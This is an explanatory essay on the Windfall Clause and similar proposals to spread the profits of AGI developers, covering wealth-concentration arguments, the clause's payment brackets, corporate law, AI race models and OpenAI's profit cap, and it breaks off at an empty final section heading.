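# The Windfall Clause and other proposals to spread the gains of AGI companies

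## Why people wanted AI companies to promise their profits in advance, 2014 to 2019

A windfall clause is a binding promise by a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to give away a set share of its profits if they ever grow far beyond what companies earn today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed it into a full proposal at Oxford University in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, capped what its investors could earn. In 2026, companies made new pledges and legislators drafted bills for public ownership of AI shares. The worry behind all of these proposals is that a handful of companies might build machines that do most of the world's paid work, and that most of the money would then go to those companies' owners.

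Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Profits from AGI could be so large that dollar figures would mislead, so researchers compare them with gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest 1% of gross world product as a rough threshold for a windfall. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) puts world output in 2017 at about $81 trillion, which makes 1% roughly $810 billion a year. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of gross world product.

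Equity means shares in a company, which give their holders a claim on its value. Ordinary shares also carry votes, which shareholders use to elect the directors, while nonvoting shares carry only the financial claim. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose, but this does not oblige them to give anyone a particular sum. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), O’Keefe attributed the problem to this structure rather than to greed, saying that corporations exist mainly to earn returns for investors.

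### How AI could concentrate wealth

A company's income goes to its workers and its owners. When machines take over tasks, the owners' share can grow, which increases inequality because capital ownership is far more unequal than wages.

How cheaper machines affect labour's share of income depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution. This is roughly the percentage by which employers shift their mix of work from people to machines when machine work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work. Labour's share rises if the elasticity is below 1 and falls if it is above 1. For example, if machine work becomes 10% cheaper and the elasticity is 0.5, employers use about 5% more of it for each hour of human work, but at the lower price they spend less on machines relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2, they use about 20% more, and spending on machines grows relative to wages. Earlier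 machines left plenty of work that only people could do, but AI that matched people at nearly everything would be a much closer substitute. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the Oxford group, Dafoe (2018) expected labour's share to become ever smaller once AI reached human level.

In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe pointed out that people throughout history had predicted mass unemployment from new technologies and had repeatedly been wrong, and he declined to predict it for AI. His case for sharing the gains did not depend on that prediction. In the 2020 interview, he described a world where most people keep their jobs and much of the gain still goes to shareholders, a small group even within the few countries where the leading AI firms are based.

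Those shareholders might own only two or three firms. An AI service costs a great deal to develop but little to provide to one more customer, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer and can undercut a newcomer. Dafoe adds that better AI attracts more customers, whose data improves the AI further. Firms can also benefit from economies of scope, the savings from doing several kinds of work. If a system can apply what it learned in one industry to another, a firm active in both has an advantage over a specialist. The world market could then end up with only a few sellers, without anyone breaking the law. O’Keefe warned in his talk that with so few sellers, prices would rise and money would move from customers to shareholders.

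Dafoe thought natural global monopolies had already begun to form, and named Google in search, Facebook in social networks and Amazon in online shopping. These examples don't fit perfectly. China shut out both Google and Facebook, as Dafoe's own agenda mentions, so governments as well as costs decide how many firms survive.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that such predictions were uncertain. Machine skills might never transfer well between industries, in which case AI would produce a separate monopoly in each industry rather than one dominant firm. AI systems might come to need less data, or privacy law might restrict its use, and either change would weaken the advantage of the firms that hold the most. They wrote that economists were far from agreement. The possibility of many separate monopolies matters most for a windfall clause, because wealth could still concentrate among owners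 without any single firm's profits reaching 1% of world output, and a clause that takes effect only at that level would then pay out nothing.

Governments can already move money from companies to the public by taxing them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes often have more democratic legitimacy than private giving, and that states can compel payment. But they worry about who would receive the money. If a company in one country sells AI services to the whole world, the host government collects most of the tax and spends it mainly on its own citizens. Every other government must find its own way to tax the company, and some will fail. The host could spend the revenue abroad, but they doubt that it would, since governments already tend to prefer domestic projects to foreign ones that do more good per dollar. Poor countries could miss out on the tax revenue and also lose the route by which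 several economies grew rich, because AI and robots might replace cheap factory labour.

Dafoe also raised the possibility that countries might compete for AI companies by cutting their taxes. He left the outcome open, since it depends on whether AI businesses can move easily or are tied to particular places, and on whether states could negotiate and enforce a global tax. He asked whether a country such as Canada can keep the returns on its AI research or will lose its talent to Silicon Valley.

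### From wealth to political power

Rich companies lobby, advertise and hire good lawyers in any economy, but O'Keefe and colleagues feared a longer-lasting influence. If a few AI firms held their position for a long time, their shareholders would have an outsized say over society throughout, which conflicts with the democratic idea that every citizen's views count equally. The report has one short paragraph on this step of the argument. Its most concrete examples of such power come much later, in a list of ways a company might avoid paying its windfall: defeating legal challenges, finding loopholes, or bribing and threatening lawmakers and judges.

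Bostrom and colleagues note that rulers have generally needed the support of soldiers, officials or the public. Automated security and surveillance would let a regime manage without that support, and its members could then keep more of the national output for themselves. Dafoe likewise argues that officers who refuse to fire on a crowd have historically been a check on dictators, and that autonomous weapons would remove it. These arguments are mainly about governments, and they apply to companies only to the extent that the companies own such systems or decide who may use them.

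AI could also strengthen ordinary citizens. Dafoe imagined personal AI advisers that help people take part in politics, and tools that let scattered voters act together. For example, an American might commit to voting for a third-party candidate if 40% of the electorate did the same. But he suspected that good advisers would arrive late, close to AGI. Bostrom and colleagues claimed that extreme concentration is more likely during a transition to very advanced AI than in ordinary times, but they didn't call it likely.

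Dafoe's agenda has only two sentences on how economic inequality affects government, and they refer researchers to the existing literature. Elsewhere he asks what rising inequality will lead the public to demand, how it will affect the legitimacy of different forms of government, and what remedies there might be.

### The common good principle and Asilomar

Bostrom had offered a starting point in 2014 with a moral norm, the "common good principle". It held that people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, only for the benefit of all humanity and in keeping with widely shared ethics. A company could honour the principle and still keep its profits up to some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, as long as it shared everything above that evenly among all people. A country could similarly agree to share whatever its economy produced above, for instance,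 90% of world output. Bostrom expected volunteers to adopt the norm first and governments to write it into law and treaties later.

A similar idea won wide support in 2017, after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, organised a conference at Asilomar in California for leading figures from universities and industry. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) recounts how the organisers collected a long list of views on managing AI and tried to condense them into principles. One principle, "Shared Prosperity", was that the wealth AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Leading researchers at Google, OpenAI and Facebook endorsed the principles.

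Endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles did not commit anyone to paying, because the text sets no amount and doesn't say who must pay. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* objects that the sharing they call for could amount to subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs, while others have enormous wealth.

How much that objection matters depends on how large the economy becomes. Bostrom and colleagues considered a case in which 5% of world output pays every person a basic income of $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, that comes to about $300 trillion a year, so world output would have to reach some $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2017 level depending on how it is measured. Output per person had doubled roughly every 35 years over the previous century. At that pace, the six or so doublings required would take some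 two hundred years, so the argument depends on AI greatly speeding up growth. If it did, even a slightly generous owner could end poverty at trivial cost. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the most important task in such a world is to ensure that generosity does not fall to zero. An income of $40,000 is well above subsistence, but whoever held the other 95% of output would still be immensely powerful.

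Another argument was that people are owed a share of the gains because they bear the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of superintelligence going wrong, though nobody asked for her consent. In fairness, she should also share the benefit if it goes well.

### Why the promise should come early

Dafoe's agenda briefly includes the argument on which the Windfall Clause is based. He wrote that people may be able to agree today to redistribute future wealth because they care less about distant money, because each extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, and because nobody knows who will have the wealth.

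As an invented example, suppose a company would owe $100 billion if it built AGI first, and has a one in a hundred chance of doing so. The expected cost of the promise is $1 billion. If the payment is twenty years away and the directors discount future money at 10% a year, the cost today is about $150 million. If the company waits until its chance is nine in ten and the payment is a year away, the same promise costs over $80 billion, and directors with a fiduciary duty would struggle to justify signing it. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore called their project time-sensitive.

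For individuals and countries, an early agreement works more like insurance. Bostrom and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of society without knowing what place they will have in it. Rawls concluded that they would protect whoever ends up worst off. The economist John Harsanyi, whom O'Keefe finds more convincing, concluded that they would maximise expected well-being. Either way, they would share a good deal, since a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. With AI, some of this ignorance is real, because nobody yet knows for certain which company or country will win. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is only partial, and it shrinks as the leaders pull ahead.

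Waiting also makes the profits harder to tax, because a company that has already made them can spend some of them resisting the tax. *The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good* therefore favors a commitment made beforehand. Signing early makes companies more willing to promise, but it does much less to keep them from breaking the promise later, since, as the paper concedes, they could use the same profits to fight it.

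*Superintelligence 28*, an online reading guide to the part of Bostrom's book on collaboration, notes that people find it easier to agree early, while nobody knows who will gain, but that few of them think the matter important at that stage. A reader replied that everyone would support the common good principle beforehand, but that no one with an advantage was likely to share afterwards. The reader suggested entangling the competing projects so thoroughly that none could seize control of the technology alone. That proposal did not address the profits.

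### Who benefits and who decides

O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately designed their clause to spread the profits from advanced AI while leaving control of it in private hands, and they call objections to this reasonable. Even in versions where a company gives away shares instead of cash, the shares would carry no votes. O'Keefe had already said in his 2019 talk that one might well think humanity should control AGI collectively, but that the project did not address this.

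Profiting from an AI company and controlling it don't always go together. Someone with nonvoting shares may grow rich but have no say in what the company builds, and a regulator may have the power to block a product without receiving any of the profit. A company could pay every dollar it had promised and still decide what its systems do, who may use them and how much risk to take.

The case for agreeing early applies to power as well as money. Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would rather be certain of running their own life than take a 10% chance of running ten lives and a 90% chance of running none. By that reasoning, people should want guarantees about who makes decisions, such as rights that nobody can take away, as well as a share of the profits. The Windfall Clause guarantees only a share of the profits, though a company that gives some of its profits away would also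 have less to spend on influence. O'Keefe and colleagues expected this to reduce the winning company's power only mildly.

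## What the Windfall Clause of 2020 asks of a company

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause as a contract between a company that signs it, called the signatory, and a distributor, which receives the donated money and spends it. Each year the company would owe an amount set by the windfall function, a schedule based on the company's profits before income tax as a share of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues offered one version of this function as an illustration and wrote that the best one might look very different.

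### The windfall function

The illustrative function works like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket. The dollar amounts below are based on the forecast in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) that the world economy will produce about $126.3 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | The same bracket in 2026 dollars | Share owed of the profits in this bracket |
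|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

A company whose profits equal 2% of world output would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits above that. The total comes to 0.209% of world output, or about 10% of the company's profits.

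O'Keefe and colleagues also give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when one forecast puts world output at $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, and $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488.12 billion.

In 2018, Saudi Aramco, the state-owned oil producer, was the only company above the first bracket. It would have owed roughly $250 million on profits of about $111 billion. The 2020 paper found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket.

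An AI company has now passed the first threshold. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that many AI systems run on, had operating income of $141 billion over its two latest quarters, including $77.5 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Operating income is close to pre-tax profit but leaves out interest and investment gains. If NVIDIA earned $77.5 billion every quarter, its annual profit would be $310 billion, about 0.25% of world output, and it would owe about $1.8 billion a year under the clause. By comparison, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter through dividends and share purchases. Its annual profit would have to quadruple from $310 billion before the 20% rate applied. An AI company that earned $100 billion a year would owe nothing.

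### Six aims behind the brackets

The Windfall Clause aims for transparency, meaning that outsiders can easily check what a company owes. Profit figures would come from the company's financial statements, and world output from a named body such as the World Bank. The contract would also have to specify how world output is measured, because the IMF publishes a second figure for 2026, $222.8 trillion, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. With that figure, NVIDIA's hypothetical bill would fall by half, to about $0.9 billion.

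The thresholds are also designed to rise with the world economy, because a profit that looks extraordinary today might be ordinary in a much richer world.

The payments also had to be large enough to reduce the harms that motivate the clause (adequacy), but not so large that signatories fell behind rivals that hadn't signed (competitiveness). The $488 billion in the example is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018. The 20% rate is close to the 21% federal tax on American corporate profits, and the company would pay it on top of its taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a company could manage this, because one with profits above 1% of world output must already be far ahead of its competitors. If its profits reached 10% of world output, it would be taking in about half of the world's revenue even with a high profit margin, and would have few competitors.

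A reader disputed this in the comments on *FHI Report*, the post that announced the proposal (FHI was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford), arguing that companies decide on investments one at a time. A project that returns 20% before tax would return only 5% after a 25% tax and a 50% payment under the clause. Few investors would accept that, so the project would not go ahead. The example uses the top rate, which no company is likely to reach. At the 20% rate, the same project would return 11%, which is still a deterrent. O'Keefe accepted that the clause would discourage some innovation but thought its benefits probably outweighed this.

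The 1% bracket exists mainly for practice. Large American companies already give away about 1% of their pre-tax profits, so the rate would be a small burden. But a company that had made small payments for years would find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound, and the distributor would have time to set up its procedures before the sums became enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues call these early payments "pre-windfall commitment".

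The last aim, incentive alignment, is that a company should always be better off earning more. Each rate therefore applies only to the profits within its bracket, so a company whose profits pass 1% of world output owes 20 cents on the next dollar. If it instead owed 20% of all its profits, that extra dollar would raise its 2026 bill from about $11 billion to $253 billion, and it would have to earn roughly another $300 billion to make up the difference. Its managers would have a strong reason to keep profits below the threshold.

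### Companies with a high value and no profits

A company can be worth a great deal without making any profit, because its share price depends on what investors expect it to earn later. An AI developer valued at $1 trillion might lose $10 billion a year because it spends so much on computers and research. It would owe nothing under the illustrative function, even though its founders could sell shares and become very rich, and the company could already have a lot of political influence.

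O'Keefe and colleagues thought a function based on market value, the combined price of all a company's shares, was especially promising. Managers can lower reported profits more easily than they can lower the share price, because shareholders object when their shares lose value. But the imaginary developer would owe money while making losses, and would have to borrow it or raise it from investors.

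A company could also pay in shares. For example, a company with 90 shares might have to issue 10 more to a nonprofit once the company's market value passed a set level. The nonprofit would then own 10% of the company and receive 10% of any future dividends. Issuing shares takes no cash, so even a loss-making company could do it. The contract could use contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares only if a specified event happens.

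The choice between cash and shares matters less for a company that can easily raise money. The same reader, a former equity analyst, pointed out that such a company could sell $1 billion of new shares to fund a cash payment, or give away $1 billion of shares and then buy back the same amount. O'Keefe replied that later feedback favoured issuing shares at signing and holding them in trust. These would rank below all other shares and be worth very little at first. Later investors would at least know about them before buying in.

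Another variant would set lower rates for companies that already have a good chance of a windfall, because the same promise costs them more. That might persuade the leading companies to sign, but the companies most likely to pay would then pay the lowest rates.

### What the promise would cost today

To estimate the cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. They assumed that it would owe $488.12 billion a year forever if it reached those earnings, and nothing otherwise. They chose 2060 because AI researchers in a survey had given 2061 as their median date for AI that outperforms people at all economically relevant tasks.

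The authors discounted these future payments at 10% a year, roughly what investors expect from internet software companies, and multiplied each payment by 0.9 for every year until it fell due. The first payment is 41 years away, and the sum of all the payments is

$488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ (1 − 0.9) ≈ $64.9 billion.

With a 1% chance of having to pay, the expected cost is $649 million.

This isn't quite how discounting at 10% works. A dollar invested at 10% grows to $1.10 in a year, so the usual method is to divide by 1.1 for each year of waiting. Multiplying by 0.9 is the same as dividing by about 1.11, and over four decades the small difference adds up. The usual method gives

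$488.12 billion ÷ 1.1⁴¹ ÷ (1 − 1/1.1) ≈ $107.9 billion,

and an expected cost of about $1.08 billion, two thirds more than the published figure. In the discussion of *FHI Report*, O'Keefe wrote that he expected a court to apply standard discounting at market rates, which would mean the higher number.

For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in 2010 dollars. *The Windfall Clause* says the clause would cost only 60% more than that. With standard discounting, it would cost 160% more, which a very large company could still afford.

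The other assumptions affect the estimate far more than this error does. At a discount rate of 5%, the expected cost rises to about $13.9 billion. If the payments began in 2030 instead of 2060, it would be about $18.8 billion even at a discount rate of 10%.

### Whether directors may sign

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so O'Keefe and colleagues focused on its law. Delaware lets companies give to charity, but directors must still act in the company's interests. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally don't second-guess a decision if the directors had no personal stake in it, informed themselves properly and rationally believed that it would benefit the company. The benefit can be something uncertain or hard to measure, such as goodwill.

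Delaware courts also require gifts to be reasonable in size. Their guide is the federal tax code, which lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. In the one Delaware case on this point, *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990), a court approved a settlement that included a company's gift to a museum built to house its chief executive's own art collection. The parties' estimates of the gift ranged from 7% to 17% of the company's net income, and the court found it reasonable without deciding which figure was right. *The Windfall Clause* found a handful of modern challenges to corporate gifts, and no American court had struck down the gift in any of them.

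Payments under the Windfall Clause could go well beyond the 10% guide. Under the illustrative function, they exceed 10% of the company's profits once those profits pass about 1.9% of world output, and reach 18% of profits when profits equal 10% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors make it. The business judgment rule exists partly to protect directors from being judged in hindsight, since otherwise they would avoid any risk that might later look foolish.

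O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause with stock options, which give an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005, when Facebook was worth about $100 million, it gave Mark Zuckerberg options to buy shares at six cents each. He used them in 2012 and 2013 and gained over $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for a company of Facebook's size in 2005, but the options were worth little at the time. They consider such pay indisputably legal.

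The comparison fits the timing better than it fits what the company receives. Facebook gave options to an executive who would work to raise the share price. A company that signs the Windfall Clause gets goodwill, and its directors would have to believe that the goodwill was worth the expected cost.

The weak point of the argument is that no court has ruled on such a promise. *The Windfall Clause* acknowledges that judges might depart from precedent, especially for such an unusual contract. It also raises the odd possibility that signing the clause could be lawful while paying under it breached the directors' duties. It predicts that courts would reject this, because a company must be able to honour a deal that was reasonable when it made it. Shareholders would normally have three years from the signing to bring a challenge. That period would probably be long over by the time any windfall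 arrived, but a company that signed shortly before its windfall would not have this protection.

Chinese company law requires businesses to "bear social responsibilities", which sounds more favourable, but courts can't enforce that provision. None of the authors was an expert in Chinese law, and they called their analysis preliminary.

### Why a company might want to sign

The expected benefits to the company therefore matter legally as well as commercially. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that signing would please customers and help the company recruit scarce AI researchers, some of whom had protested their employers' military and immigration contracts. They cite Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang's 2013 finding that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. That study is only suggestive here, because it compares firms by their existing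 reputations and the clause might not require a payment for decades.

*The Windfall Clause* also argues that signing would reduce political risk. If a company became enormously rich while many people lost their jobs, governments might tax it heavily or seize it. A company that had promised to share its profits worldwide might avoid some of this, and other countries would have a reason to object if its host government took it over. The benefits of signing would start at once, but most of the costs would come much later, if at all.

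"The Windfall Clause" cites a precedent from the Belgian Congo. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb, and worried about criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to how much the company had earned. The company thought giving money away could protect it, though it made the offer only after earning the profits.

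There is some tension in the case for signing, because O'Keefe and colleagues describe the clause as a costly signal of good intentions, while their legal argument depends on its being cheap. They address the related objection that a promise can't be worth much to the public if it costs the company so little. They reply that shareholders discount distant payments heavily, but the public shouldn't discount a lasting concentration of wealth and power in the same way, because it would do as much harm in 2060 as today. They add that the promise could reassure people even if no windfall ever came. It would do so only if people believed the company would pay.

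### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues set four aims for distributing the money. It should do as much good as possible (effectiveness), and nobody should be able to divert it for selfish or narrowly national purposes (accountability). Everyone should have some voice in how it is spent, perhaps through elections or international organisations (legitimacy). Companies should also find the arrangement attractive enough to sign (buy-in), and the paper suggests letting them influence some of the spending. These aims can conflict, most obviously when a company's influence over the money makes the distributor less accountable to everyone else.

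An appendix sketches three possible distributors. One, the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to choose projects backed by strong evidence. To guard against corruption, several managers would have to approve each grant, and none could approve one that mainly benefited their own country. The fund could also cap what any one country receives. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. The fund's charter would therefore give an outside party the right to monitor the managers and sue them.

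The Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. It could pay out cash or invest for future generations, and beneficiaries could hold the trustees to account in court. Equal treatment gives it a strong claim to legitimacy, but each share would be small. Among the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the $488 billion from the earlier example comes to about $64 each per year. *The Windfall Clause* also doubts that cash alone would do the most good, since the charity evaluator GiveWell rated malaria prevention and deworming as more cost-effective than cash. The trust might also offer to buy the company or its assets, which would return some of the money to investors. No other part of the three sketches could transfer ownership of the AI itself.

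The AI for Good Fund would fund uses of AI that help meet the United Nations' development goals, such as ending poverty and hunger. Separate teams would work on areas such as health and infrastructure, and an oversight body would fund or close them based on their performance. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives could all sit on its board. A company could pay part of what it owed in services if a team asked for them. Signatories would probably like this design best, because it would advertise the benefits of their technology and give them a role in spending the money they had given.

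O'Keefe and colleagues did not choose between these designs or settle on a final windfall function. They wrote that they were "not very confident" that companies should adopt the clause at all, and that it might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably distorted investment.

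## Whether companies would sign and keep such promises: theory and OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 to 2025

In 2020 the case for signing a windfall clause relied mostly on goodwill and on avoiding harsher treatment by governments. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added that a pledge might also make AI development safer. If losing the race hurts a company less, it has less reason to cut corners to win.

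### A race in which safety costs speed

Bova and colleagues extended a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In the model, each company has a capability, which is how fast it would develop advanced AI if it took no precautions. Each company chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster.

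The companies' capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum, μ, so a low μ means that they are similarly capable. Enmity, e, measures how much a company minds a rival winning. When e is 0, a rival's victory is as good as the company's own, and when e is 1, it is as bad as a disaster. A disaster gives every company a payoff of 0. If the winner's safety is s, its expected payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − e)s.

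Suppose the companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can draw level by choosing s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore stays behind only if es is no more than Δ, so the leader can choose safety of up to Δ/e, with a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. If enmity e is 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead would choose safety of only 0.1, leaving a 90% chance of disaster.

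Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster with n companies is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), as long as μ is below e. For two companies, a capability range of 0.5 and enmity of 1, the risk is

1 − 0.5/(1 × 3) ≈ 83%.

Each company wins half the time and gets nothing from losing, so its expected payoff is half of 0.167, or 0.083.

A windfall clause adds two variables. One is the share of the prize that the winner must donate, τ. The other is donation enmity, d, which measures how bad a company finds it for the prize to go to good causes, on the same scale as e. If the companies pledge half the prize and d is 0.4, the prize is worth 1 − τd = 0.8 to the winner instead of 1. But the pledge also multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd) = 0.625, because half of the prize now goes to the same causes whoever wins. The risk of disaster becomes

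1 − 0.5/(0.625 × 3) ≈ 73%,

and each company's expected payoff becomes

0.8 × 0.267 × (½ + ½ × 0.375) ≈ 0.147.

Each company has promised away half of its winnings and still expects to do about 75% better than before. The same formulas give these results for other pledges, with d still at 0.4:

| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff per company |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 0.083 |
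| 20% | 81% | 0.100 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.147 |
| 90% | 28% | 0.425 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.600 |

Most of the benefit comes from very large pledges. In this example, the 20% and 50% rates of the 2020 clause would still leave a disaster much more likely than not. A pledge of the whole prize would make every company better off as long as donation enmity was below about 0.92. In the calmer race that Bova and colleagues use as their main example (a capability range of 2 and enmity of 0.5), the limit is only 0.4. Companies gain more from a pledge when the race is more dangerous, though Bova and colleagues advise policymakers not to make it more dangerous for that reason.

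These results assume that every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only once all of them have signed, which protects a signatory from rivals that refuse but lets any one company block the agreement. The model also assumes that every company loses everything in a disaster, and that no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. A company that thinks the danger is small, or expects to survive it, has less reason to give up profits for safety.

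Finally, the model assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues checked whether companies would want to leave the clause once they learned who was ahead, and found that they usually would not. For a leader with an advantage of 0.1 and donation enmity of 0.4, a pledge of about 94% would make it possible to choose full safety and would raise the expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.625. But once the leader had won safely, keeping the whole prize would be worth 1. If its rivals expect it to break the promise, the pledge does not make the race safer. Bova and colleagues recognise this as the largest concern about credibility and refer to the 2020 report's discussion of it.

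*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the 2020 proposal would mainly benefit companies' managers and leave them with more power than ordinary corporate governance would. The race model treats each company as a single decision-maker, but if managers could influence where the donations went, winning might matter more to them personally even if it mattered less to shareholders.

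### Ways to avoid paying

A signatory might try to move its profits to a parent company or subsidiary that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the parent company sign and count the whole group's profits. A company also couldn't avoid donating by first paying out its money as dividends, because American law allows dividends only from what remains after a company's debts, and a binding promise to donate counts as a debt.

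Selling the AI to a company that has not signed looks more promising, but the sale price would count as profit. Suppose an AI system is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes two thirds, leaving shareholders $1 trillion. If the company sells the system for less than $3 trillion, the clause takes two thirds of the sale price, so shareholders get less than $1 trillion.

Investors might prefer companies that have made no promise. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could pay the distributor in shares and give new investors preferred shares, which would have a prior claim on the windfall, though this might require changing the company's charter. Because the promise costs more as a windfall gets closer, they also treat a company's signature as evidence that it does not expect one soon. This protects signatories from accusations of hype, but it also suggests that companies are more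 likely to sign when they are less likely to owe anything.

The hardest case is a company rich enough to defy the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues propose choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor a stake in the company and access to any AI that could help the company in court. They admit that these measures would not completely prevent defiance, and that the survival of the rule of law depends on much more than one contract.

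John Bridge, then a law student, argued in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* that a company might be able to escape its promise without defying anyone. He examined English law, where the usual remedy for a broken contract is damages that put the injured party where it would have been if the contract had been kept. Courts estimate the chance of an uncertain loss but ignore losses that are "remote speculation". A judge might well consider a windfall of 1% of world output too speculative until shortly before it happened. If the company broke the contract early, the distributor might recover very little.

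A court can also order a company to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. But courts usually refuse if they think money would be adequate compensation, and the clause is a promise to pay money. They also refuse if the promise was a pure gift, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with someone who acted in good faith.

In Bridge's example, a shareholder privately believes that one of the company's units has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder gets the company to sell the unit to a firm that has not signed, in exchange for that firm's shares, which the company then passes on to its own shareholders. Outsiders don't yet know what the unit is worth, so the price is too low to trigger the clause, and the shareholders collect the windfall later through their shares in the buyer. This gets around the 2020 reply about asset sales. To undo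 the deal, the distributor would have to prove what the unit was worth, that this was enough to trigger the clause, that the company broke its obligations deliberately or negligently, and that the buyer acted in bad faith.

A company close to a windfall could therefore pay the full amount for certain, or break the contract and face only some chance of paying that amount plus legal fees. Lawyers call breaking a contract "efficient breach" when it costs less than keeping it. Bridge left out reputation and the directors' consciences, which would make breach less attractive. His argument is also weaker once a company has reported windfall profits, because no judge could then call them speculative.

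He suggested letting a panel of experts set the damages and giving the company something in return for its promise. He also suggested having the company promise a unique class of shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order the delivery of something the distributor couldn't buy elsewhere. The contract could also state that a windfall was not remote speculation, but he thought a court would probably strike that out as a penalty. He did not think these changes would stop a well-advised company, and he recommended getting an experienced barrister's opinion. He shelved the project in 2023.

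### OpenAI's profit cap

No court has had to enforce a windfall clause, but OpenAI made a promise with a similar purpose. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees.

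Unlike the Windfall Clause, the cap depended on what each investor had earned, so the nonprofit could receive money long before the company's profits approached 1% of world output. At the time, TechCrunch suggested that a limit of 10 or 20 times the investment might have achieved many of the same goals.

Less is known about later rounds. OpenAI said in 2019 that it negotiated a cap with each investor and expected the multiples to fall. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post that collects public statements, cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023, by which time Microsoft had invested about $13 billion. The $92 billion target was about seven times that investment, which is consistent with Altman's statement,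 but it was Microsoft's goal and not necessarily its cap.

The cap may also have loosened before OpenAI removed it. According to the same post, *The Information* and *The Economist* reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would reach about 250 times by 2030 and 9,500 times by 2050. An investment that grew by less than 20% a year would fall further below its cap every year.

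### Why OpenAI replaced the cap with shares

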